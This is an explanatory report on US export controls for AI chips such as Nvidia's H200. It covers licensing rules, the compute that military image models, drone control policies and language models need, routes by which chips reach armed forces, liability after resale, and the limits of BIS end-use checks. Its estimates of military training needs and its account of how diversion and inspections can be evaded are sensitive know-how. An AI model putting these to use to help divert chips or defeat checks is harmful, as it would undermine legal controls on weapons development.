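# Exported AI chips and military model training: what control is lost at sale, and how cloud access differs

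## AI chips and the rules on exporting them

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on who abroad may receive the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence. The United States has the strictest set. It introduced them in October 2022, with China as the main target, and has rewritten them several times since. The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of civilian goods with military uses. Its reasons were largely military. According to the preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials feared in 2022 that certain foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use advanced AI to make faster and more accurate decisions, to plan and supply operations, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming.

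### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a satellite photograph, into an output by multiplying it through large tables of numbers called weights. Almost all of this work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, over and over. An accelerator does many thousands of these steps at once, far more than an ordinary processor, and has fast memory beside its arithmetic units to keep them supplied with data. Nvidia's H200 is the most important chip in the recent American rules. NVIDIA (2023) lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of up to 700 watts, in servers of four or eight chips.

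The same H200 chip can be used for both training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, which at first produce meaningless output. Developers feed the model data, and an optimisation algorithm repeatedly scores the output and adjusts the weights slightly until the output is good. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, on an input such as a question or an image.

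Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without having to train it. Some developers publish their weights, and such models are called open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated weights as valuable property because a model's design and supporting code are often public, or are easier to reverse engineer than new weights are to train.

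The first reason large training runs need thousands of chips is speed. A run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. The leading models of 2023 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train. One H200 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it would need more than 300 years for a run of that size. Ten thousand H200s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed would finish in about a month.

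Memory sets a second limit. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is more than fourteen H200s can hold. Training takes more memory because the optimisation algorithm also stores several numbers for every weight. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight in total, which would fill more than a hundred H200s before the developer adds any for speed.

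The chips must also exchange data quickly. Typically, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. All the groups then combine their results before the next step begins, so one slow link can delay the whole cluster. For this reason, the H200 has a dedicated connection to neighbouring chips that carries 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as its standard connection, according to NVIDIA's figures. Inference is much less demanding. A single server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a finished model of 500 billion weights at two bytes each.

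BIS based its 2025 strategy on this difference. If the most advanced models need very large clusters, a government can slow their spread by controlling the chips used in those clusters and the weights of the models trained on them. This reasoning works well for the largest models, applies less to models that a few servers can train, and barely applies to models whose weights are already on the internet.

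### How the rules measure a chip

An export rule needs a number that marks off the chips it covers. The American number is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is the count of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. For the H200, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips multiplications by zero in models prepared for it. The export rules count the speed without the shortcut. NVIDIA notes on the datasheet of the H100, the H200's predecessor, that its speeds are half as high without sparsity, and halving the H200's figure gives 1,979 trillion. So the sum is:

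1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H200 does half as many operations a second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts twice as much toward TPP, so the TPP is the same. A manufacturer therefore can't lower such a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different number format. The TPPs of chips used together are added, so a server with eight H200s has a TPP of about 126,700.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses a TPP of 4,800 as a threshold for the most powerful chips, and the H200 has more than three times that. Under the January 2026 rule, printed in the Federal Register (2026), a chip bound for China can qualify for a more lenient review if its TPP is below 21,000, and the H200's is well below that limit.

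TPP is a rough measure. It is a theoretical peak that leaves out memory and links, which determine how much of that peak a real training run achieves. The January 2026 rule added a separate limit on memory speed. TPP also does not depend on a chip's use, so an H200 has the same TPP whether it sorts photographs or trains a targeting model.

### The vocabulary of export law

The American rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises a list of controlled items, licence requirements for them and a ban on moving them without permission. BIS works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State on export control. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department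 and the National Security Council with writing the rule of November 2026.

The law covers three kinds of movement. If a firm in California ships a server to a distributor in Malaysia, that is an export. If the distributor sends the server on to Hong Kong, that is a reexport. If it hands the server to another company inside Malaysia, or if the server's use changes there, that is an in-country transfer. All three can need a US licence, but the lenient review of January 2026 applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a reexport or transfer of the same chip within China.

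The end user is whoever finally operates the item, and the end use is what they do with it. The Californian seller may only ever deal with the Malaysian distributor, which is not the end user and does not reliably indicate the end use.

BIS reviews each licence application under a policy set in advance. Applicants can expect a licence under a presumption of approval and a refusal under a presumption of denial. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular buyer and shipment. A change in the review policy can open or close a market even when the list of controlled chips stays the same.

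The EAR contain two main families of rules, and much of the argument over AI chips depends on the difference between them. Under a destination rule, whether the seller needs a licence depends on the item and the country it is going to. The most important country group is Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China but name Macau separately. Under an end-use or end-user rule, the seller needs a licence because of what the buyer will do with the item or who the buyer is, even if the destination alone would not require one.

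An export's destination is easy to check because it is on the shipping papers, but the seller may never see how the item is later used. End-use rules therefore often depend on the seller's "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, as well as certainty. A seller who deliberately avoids finding out can have knowledge in this sense, but a seller may lack it if the buyer answers sensible questions with convincing lies.

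Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also required a licence for advanced chips delivered anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the destination rules did not cover.

### Why US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

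Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them in Taiwan. A chip can go from there to a server factory and on to a customer without ever entering the United States. American law still covers it under the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip factories rely heavily on American software and machines, so their chips usually meet this condition.

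For example, BIS once added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) then needed a BIS licence to send these developers the chips they had designed.

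The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has extended this reach over time. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added rules of the same type. A month later, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed the checks that foundries and chip packagers make on their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and they have fewer permitted ways to show otherwise. The law firm adds that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still has worldwide scope.

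### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them |
| October 2023 | Simpler performance test, more countries, and a worldwide licence requirement for firms with parents in Country Group D:5 or Macau |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips and some model weights, which BIS never enforced |
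| January 2026 | Case-by-case review, in place of presumed refusal, for exports of the H200 and similar chips to China |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to firms with parents in Country Group D:5 or Macau |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster pointed out that parts of the rule had codified older BIS guidance, so companies could not be sure in the meantime which of those parts still applied.

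On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The November 2026 rule therefore refers to "SI semiconductors", where the January rule referred to "AI commodities". Both phrases describe the same kind of chip, and the new term does not mean that the models running on these chips surpass human abilities. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

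### A decision at the border, a use years later

Every rule in the table depends on a legally defined event, usually a shipment. Before that event, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse the licence, attach conditions, or demand papers about the buyer. It has less power over goods that have already left, and it has long planned around this. When some companies complained that the October 2022 controls had come into force too quickly, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

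An AI chip can run for years, while a training run may take only a few weeks. A run that trains a military model could therefore come in the chip's second or third year, after the first owner has sold it or begun renting it out. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to confirm in a licence application that their chips are not for a military end use, but this is a forecast about chips they will no longer possess.

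BIS has acknowledged this difficulty. Its November 2026 rule also covers data centres that start serving restricted customers after the chips arrive, and requires the owner or operator to apply for a licence at that point. But the rule relies on a company abroad to report a change in its own business. If the company doesn't, American officials must find out how the chips are being used before they can act, and by then it is too late to stop the shipment.

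## How many chips military AI training needs

Training a military AI system can take from one desktop graphics card to more than ten thousand data-centre chips, depending on its task. A small laboratory can train an image model that picks out vehicles, or a control policy that flies a drone. Training a general language model for planning and intelligence takes a very large cluster, but an army that obtains a trained model can adapt it on one or two servers.

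### The arithmetic of a training run

Developers estimate the size of a language model's training run with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how it should change takes about four more operations.

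A second formula turns FLOP into time:

time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For a well-run cluster, 40 per cent is a reasonable figure.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand H200s, each running at 40 per cent of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would finish in about 18 days, while a single server of eight would need 63 years.

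Adapting a finished model takes far less computation than training it from scratch. The developer briefly continues training the model on specialised text, such as manuals, reports or intercepted messages. Training the same model on one billion tokens, roughly the length of several thousand books, takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/15,000 of the original run's computation. Eight H200s could do that in about a day and a half.

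| Training run | FLOP | 8 H200s | 64 H200s | 10,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63 years | 8 years | 18 days |
| 7 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 5 months | 19 days | 3 hours |
| Adapting a 70-billion-weight model with 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 days | 5 hours | under 2 minutes |

The shortest times in the last column are theoretical, because a small job split among ten thousand chips would leave most of them idle. At the other end of the table, the limit is memory. At 16 bytes per weight, training a 70-billion-weight model fills 1,120 of the 1,128 gigabytes in a server of eight H200s, which leaves almost no room for the intermediate results of the calculation. In practice, a developer would use two servers, or freeze the original weights and train a small add-on.

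The formula also counts only one successful run. Developers use a good deal more compute on experiments and failed attempts, and lately on inference as part of training. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, pointed out in 2025 that developers now use inference chips to generate synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The true total for a leading model is therefore well above the formula's estimate, though the formula is a fair guide for a short adaptation if the developer knows what to do.

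### Image models that recognise targets

An image model takes a picture from a satellite, drone or infrared camera and labels the parts that show objects such as lorries or ships. It learns from pictures that people have already labelled.

Many image models cut each picture into patches and treat every patch like a token, so the same formula gives a rough estimate of the computation needed. Suppose a model has 300 million weights, each picture makes 1,000 patches, and the developer trains on a million pictures, going through the full set a hundred times. The run takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 16 hours on eight H200s. On much slower chips it might take a few weeks, which would rarely stop a weapons programme.

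Good training images are harder to get than chips. *SkyDreamer* (2025), a paper on autonomous drone racing, gives a small example in which a drone had to find the square gates of a race track in its camera images. When the gates were bright orange, 200 hand-labelled photographs were enough to train the image model. For dark gates in front of similar-looking machinery, the researchers used 700 labelled photographs and 8,500 synthetic ones. The model still mistook one part of the hall for a gate, so they had to cover that part.

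Battlefields contain objects that a model can confuse with its targets. An enemy hides military vehicles under netting and parks them among civilian ones, and the model's developer may have few pictures of them from the right sensor, angle and season. This also slows testing, because an army needs to know how often the model will mistake a bus for a troop carrier in conditions it has not yet encountered. Engineers then have to fit the model to a particular camera and to the system that passes its output to a commander or a weapon. Extra chips help produce synthetic pictures but do little for collecting real ones, testing the model or fitting it to equipment.

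Military researchers use restricted chips for this work when they can get them. A Reuters investigation, printed in the Taipei Times in October 2025, described a patent application filed in June 2025 by the Chinese military's Rocket Force University of Engineering. The application covers a system for detecting targets in images taken from a distance and lists Nvidia's A100 as the chip used to train the model. The United States had banned exports of the A100 to China in 2022. Reuters cautioned that a patent does not necessarily mean a working system.

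Evidence that a military project used an advanced chip does not show that the project needed it. Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued for stricter controls in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) but conceded that several military applications, especially computer vision, do not necessarily require advanced chips.

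### Control policies learned in simulation

A control policy is a neural network that takes in the state of a machine, such as a drone's position, speed and tilt, and returns commands many times a second. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A drone's policy at first flies more or less at random. It gains points for progress and loses them for crashing, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring commands more likely. The simulator generates all the data, so nobody has to label any, and crashes damage no hardware.

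Drone racing is the best-documented case, because researchers publish details that armed forces keep secret. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that races through square gates using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Its control policy is a tiny neural network, with two layers of 128 units and about 21,000 weights. A hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation with an Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card.

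Flight simulation and other overheads must have taken most of the 50 minutes. Even if the training algorithm went over every step ten times, one H200 would finish the network's arithmetic, as estimated by the formula, in under a second. A faster AI chip would therefore have saved the team less time than a buyer might expect from its price.

The harder part was moving from the simulator to a real drone. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the policy on the real track for about 50 seconds in total, while an external motion-tracking system recorded the drone's true position. They used these flights to estimate the errors in the simulator and the drone's own sensors, added those errors to the simulation, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. In simulated tests with realistic errors, policies that had not been trained on these errors could not complete a single lap.

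Swift then raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races, beating each pilot more often than it lost. It also set the fastest time by half a second. In eight of its ten losses, it hit a gate or the other drone. It could not recover from a crash, and its vision could fail if the lighting or surroundings differed from those in its training data.

Since 2023, newer systems have removed some of these limits. In April 2025, in Abu Dhabi, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The organisers supplied the drones, set the track and allowed no external tracking at any stage. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, reported a top speed of 28 metres a second, or about 100 kilometres an hour. The policy that steered the drone has about 10,000 weights, fewer than Swift's, and runs on the drone's flight controller,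 a small processor that sends 500 commands a second to the motors. *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026, according to a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (张, 2026, *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*).

In *On Your Own* (2025), by Bosello and colleagues, the human pilot was still faster than the drone, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against 5.60. The Delft drone came only third in a race among four autonomous drones, because it could not detect the others and flew into one. An armed force would care more about that failure than about the lap record. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledged that such fast flight has offensive and defensive military uses, though they hoped that the main applications would be civilian.

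The computing needed has grown, but from a very low base. The *SkyDreamer* policy works almost directly from camera images, whereas Swift's relied on a separate estimate of the drone's position. Training it took about 50 hours, sixty times as long as Swift's, but used only roughly half of one A100. The drone then flew 75 real laps on three small tracks without a crash.

Air combat would need a richer simulator, with radar, missiles and an opponent that also learns. Drone racing is too different to show how much computing that would take, but a run that needed ten thousand times as much computing as Swift's would take less than a week on 64 of the same gaming cards, if the work divided evenly. The developer would run short of accurate data on enemy aircraft and missiles, and of chances to test the policy in a real aeroplane, before running short of chips.

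### Language models for planning and intelligence

A language model takes in text and returns text. A military staff could give it thousands of reports, messages and sensor logs and get back a summary, a list of likely enemy moves or a draft plan. Bresnick found this kind of decision support prominent in Chinese procurement documents, along with requests to combine data from many sensors. Language models are the only kind of military system that depends on a very large training run, because a model has to learn language and a great deal about the world before it is useful on a specialised subject.

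Running the finished model takes fewer chips than training it. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token the model reads or writes. Suppose 10,000 officers each use a million tokens a day with a 70-billion-weight model, and the chips reach only 10 per cent of their peak speed, mostly because memory access limits them. They would need about 160 H200s, or twenty servers. Automated agents that work around the clock could multiply that several times over. Bresnick argued on similar grounds that a shortage of advanced hardware could hold back the Chinese military's plan to use AI across all its branches.

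Other limits are at least as hard to overcome. Major wars are rare, so a model has few real examples of good and bad plans to learn from, and many of the records are secret. Testing is difficult because there is no known right answer to check a plan against. A war game can show that a model's plan beats a simulated enemy, but that result is only as good as the simulation. The model also has to be connected to databases, maps and radios that different firms built in different decades. Finally, somebody has to notice when the model is wrong. Bresnick suggested that China's armed forces may want decision support partly to make up for a weak and inexperienced officer corps, but such officers are also the least likely to catch a mistake stated confidently.

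### The computer inside the weapon

A drone or missile that recognises targets on its own needs an onboard computer to run a model trained elsewhere. Civilian robots usually use a small module such as Nvidia's Jetson. Swift carried a Jetson TX2, which took 40 milliseconds to find the gates in one image. The Delft drone and the *SkyDreamer* drone each carried a newer Jetson Orin NX.

Nvidia Jetson modules have turned up in Russian weapons for years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* listed one in the Lancet-3 attack drone and credited it with the ability to seek and track objects autonomously. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reported that Ukrainian specialists had found a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera in a Shahed drone shot down in June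 2025. In August 2026, the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* reported one in a cruise missile. It said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. That caution is appropriate because a recovered module proves that the weapon could run a model, but someone would need to examine the software to establish whether it did.

The finds also cover few types of component and weapon. In a lawyer's newsletter, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) reports searching Ukraine's public database of weapon parts in November and counting nine Nvidia records among 6,377. Each record describes a type of component in a type of weapon, so the count doesn't show how many modules Russia has used.

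These modules are poor evidence about the control of training chips. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* reports that the Jetson in the missile has 16 gigabytes of memory. The 70-billion-weight model in the worked example takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A Jetson can easily hold an image model, but it is no substitute for a data-centre chip. An army also needs one module for every drone and loses it with the drone, whereas it needs to train the model only once and can copy the weights into every drone for free.

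Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, also noted that export controls cover AI accelerators but not hardware that runs models locally. This is true of the performance limits on AI chips, but selling that hardware to Russia can still be illegal. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone*, Nvidia described its Jetson modules as consumer-grade products for students, developers and start-ups, said they were not available in Russia, and promised to cut off any distributor that broke US export controls. After the module turned up in the missile, Nvidia pointed out that many resellers offer used Jetsons. Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia in 2022, and the Orin NX found in the missile came out a year later, so it must have got there through a third party.

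### Three routes from chip to military use

The most direct route is for the armed forces to own the chips, as when a military institute buys servers and trains its own models on them. End-user rules cover this case if the seller knows who the buyer is, but it may not. Bresnick found clear evidence that China's military seeks American chips but no sign that American companies supply it, and concluded that third-party distributors probably do. A few servers from a distributor would be enough to train image models and control policies.

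A second possibility is that a contractor or university trains the model on its own chips and hands over the result. That organisation may also do a lot of civilian work, and it can use the same cluster to train a medical model one month and a targeting model the next. The Reuters review in the Taipei Times identified 35 patent applications over two years that mention A100s, from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities under US sanctions with a record of defence research. Screening works tolerably against such well-known institutions because a seller can look up their names. A new private contractor with three defence contracts is much harder to spot. The patent applications also give little information about how the chips arrived, and Reuters could not tell whether the universities had acquired theirs before the ban.

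The armed forces can also adopt a civilian model without taking any part in buying the chips that trained it. An internet company could buy ten thousand chips for its own business, tell the exporter so, train a general language model and publish the weights. A military institute could then download the weights, adapt the model in a couple of days on a server or two, and run it on whatever chips it has. Bresnick's example is DeepSeek, whose models were trained on Nvidia chips and appear repeatedly in Chinese military tenders.

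Screening the buyer does little against this. The exporter can truthfully give the assurance about military end use that the January 2026 rule requires. The internet company's headquarters, owners and customers would all pass inspection, and a more thorough check would only confirm that the buyer is a civilian company. The company may not know that the military uses its model, since anyone can download open weights without asking. The developer could just as easily be in California or Paris as in Hangzhou.

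A company that keeps its model's weights unpublished has more control over military use, because the military would have to ask it for access. The company might not be able to refuse its own government, however.

Limiting the total number of chips that civilian developers have can affect this route, but it is a much less targeted measure. It slows a country's whole AI industry in order to weaken the models that its army might later use, and it affects the developer of a translation service as much as any other developer.

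### Do armies need too few chips for export limits to matter?

A common objection to the controls is that military training needs so few chips that no export limit could prevent it. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo made a similar argument to Reuters, saying that "recycling small quantities of old, second-hand products doesn't enable anything new" and that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications".

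For narrow systems, the objection is largely correct. Swift needed one gaming card. According to IFP, Chinese companies had outstanding orders in 2025 for 1.3 million H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. If a thousandth of those chips were diverted to a military programme, it would have 1,300 chips, enough for more than 160 servers. Even with perfect enforcement, the programme would still have Chinese chips. Bresnick put Huawei's 2026 output of its newest AI chips at 750,000, which is far more than a laboratory that trains image models needs, though small compared with American production.

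But the same arithmetic counts against Rizzo's remark about second-hand products. If a few servers are enough to train a target recogniser or adapt a language model, small quantities of old chips enable quite a lot. Rizzo also said that restricted products would be useless to a military without support, software or maintenance, but the patent applications suggest that researchers have used them anyway, at least for experiments.

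The main reply to the objection is that general models need many chips, and armies increasingly want what general models can do. IFP calculated that a Chinese data centre would break an existing US rule on supercomputers at about 2,700 H20s, and that Tencent, one of the buyers, would have needed at least four months to train its Hunyuan-Large model without crossing that limit. IFP inferred that Tencent had probably built something larger. An order of 1.3 million chips would have filled about 500 data centres just below the limit, which no company would sensibly build. Clusters of this size are expensive, conspicuous and hard to fill with chips smuggled in small quantities.

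This reply is sound about training, but it implies that the controls delay the military indirectly, by limiting the quality of the civilian models available to it. Bresnick called export controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon more time. On the Chinese side, Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". His remark is weak evidence, because a colonel has reasons to understate the damage in public, and perhaps to overstate it when asking for money.

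How long the delay lasts depends on two things outside the exporter's control. One is China's domestic chip production. Bresnick noted that Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, had already released a model trained on Chinese chips, so a shortage of American chips makes training slower and more expensive but not impossible. The other is whether developers elsewhere release the weights of their models. A limit that would hold Chinese developers back by a year delays them for less time if someone elsewhere releases the weights of an equally good model before the year is up.

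## What legal control remains after delivery

Once an H200 reaches its buyer, it normally runs without the seller's permission or any connection to the seller. After the owner installs driver software on the server, the chip needs only power, cooling and data. A military laboratory can keep the server on a network with no internet link, so that nobody outside can tell it is running. Nvidia has written software that can show which country some newer chips are in. But the company stresses that it can't use this software to switch a chip off, according to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

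A chip still works after an illegal resale, so the law can act only on the people who handle it. Officials can forbid an owner to resell the chip, punish the sellers they catch and deter others. To do any of this, they have to learn what happened to the chip and be able to reach the people responsible.

### Who is liable after a resale

American officials say "the law follows the goods", meaning that US export controls still apply to a chip after it changes hands. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that foreign companies and individuals who resell AI chips are therefore liable under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). If a distributor in Malaysia buys a server legally and sends it to China two years later, the distributor needs a US licence for the second shipment.

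Earlier sellers are not automatically liable for an illegal resale. Suppose a Californian server maker sells a server with Nvidia chips to the Malaysian distributor, which sells it to a small reseller, which sells it to a Chinese military institute without a licence. The reseller has broken American law. Nvidia, the server maker and the distributor are each responsible for that last sale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the server.

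Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so a seller can have it even if the buyer admits nothing. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists red flags that a deal may not be what it seems, such as an order far too large for the buyer's business, a configuration that doesn't suit the declared location, or a customer who turns down the installation and training that such equipment usually needs. A seller who notices a red flag must ask about it, and should hold the shipment or consult BIS if the answers don't resolve the doubt.

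The guidance also forbids "self-blinding", which is avoiding information to stay ignorant. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the intended end use. Such a company cannot use its ignorance as a defence.

The knowledge standard works best on the first sale or two, where the seller meets the buyer and can ask questions. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a handful of large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply a much more scattered network of small resellers around the world. With each resale, the manufacturer knows less about the customer, and it becomes harder to prove it knew enough to be liable. A stricter rule could make manufacturers liable for every later sale, but that would include deals they had no practical way to monitor.

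BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export without proving intent, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* puts the maximum fine at about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal. For large chip orders the second figure sets the limit, so an illegal sale worth $100 million could bring a fine of $200 million.

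BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026. His written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), lists a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, over illegal transshipment, and $36 million in penalties in a case involving Bosch, the German engineering group. A reseller set up last year to handle one deal has much less to lose than companies like these, which have staff, customers and bank accounts at risk.

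### Jurisdiction without a right of entry

The United States can declare that a server in Shenzhen is subject to its regulations, but BIS agents cannot lawfully search the data centre that houses it unless China agrees. International law bars a country's agents from carrying out searches or arrests on another country's territory without that country's consent.

Officials therefore rely on measures they can take from the United States. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, put it on the Entity List or refuse future licences. The Justice Department can indict the people involved and ask another government to extradite them. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, so US prosecutors cannot get custody of a defendant there unless he leaves the country.

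Records are also hard to get. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. Even a Chinese buyer that wanted to hand over its server logs to clear its name might need its government's permission. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracking chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because tracking requires access to company records and perhaps on-site inspections.

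### How an official end-use check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects delivered goods mainly through end-use checks, in which an American official visits the buyer. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) described these checks as a critical element of the bureau's work. Some take place before BIS decides on a licence, to establish whether the buyer is genuine. Checks on goods that have already arrived are called post-shipment verifications.

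BIS officials first choose a shipment by looking through licence records, export filings and tips, favouring sensitive goods, unfamiliar buyers and routes that smugglers have used before. They then pass the case to an export control officer, a BIS official posted to an American embassy or consulate, or to a team that travels from the United States.

The officer needs the host government's consent, which many governments give routinely. Visits in China follow a procedure that the US and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on in 2004. BIS sends its request to China's Ministry of Commerce, which contacts the company, arranges the visit and sends its own officials along. The buyer therefore knows about the visit in advance, and the ministry can influence its timing.

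At the site, the officer asks to see the goods, compares serial numbers with the shipping papers and questions the staff about their work. The check depends on good records, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records show how many items a buyer has received over time, which can differ from how many should be there today, and that the ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. In a case involving the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors allege that smugglers set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

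Afterwards, the officer reports whether the check was favourable, unfavourable or inconclusive. If BIS cannot establish that a buyer is genuine, it can add the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes further American exports to that buyer harder. Since October 2022 BIS has also followed a timetable when a government blocks checks. After 60 days without a visit, it can begin to put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can begin to move the company to the stricter Entity List. The threat has had some effect, because the Chinese ministry resumed visits after BIS announced the policy, and BIS removed a number of Chinese companies from the Unverified List that December. But the penalty applies to future purchases, and the company still has the chips that the officer came to check.

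Even an honest visit has statistical limits. Take a data centre with 10,000 H200s in 1,250 servers. An inspector picks serial numbers at random from the delivery list and asks to see each server. If 12 servers have gone, about 1 per cent, the chance of overlooking all of them is roughly:

(1 − servers checked ÷ 1,250)¹²

A small team could check about 275 servers in a day or two, which would leave a 5 per cent chance of not noticing that servers are gone. A single server can be enough to adapt a large language model, but if only one has gone, the inspector has to check 1,188 of the 1,250 to be equally sure of noticing.

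Even a full count would show only where the servers are. An inspector would have to ask for files to learn what the buyer has used the servers for, a much more intrusive request than the 2004 procedure was designed for.

### The size of the inspection force

BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, a record at the time. They covered every kind of controlled goods, from machine tools to laboratory equipment, in dozens of countries.

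Kessler's testimony put the number of enforcement officials abroad at 25 in July 2026. A year earlier, Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 export control officers, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same posts. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reported that BIS had officers in only nine places outside the United States.

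| | 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

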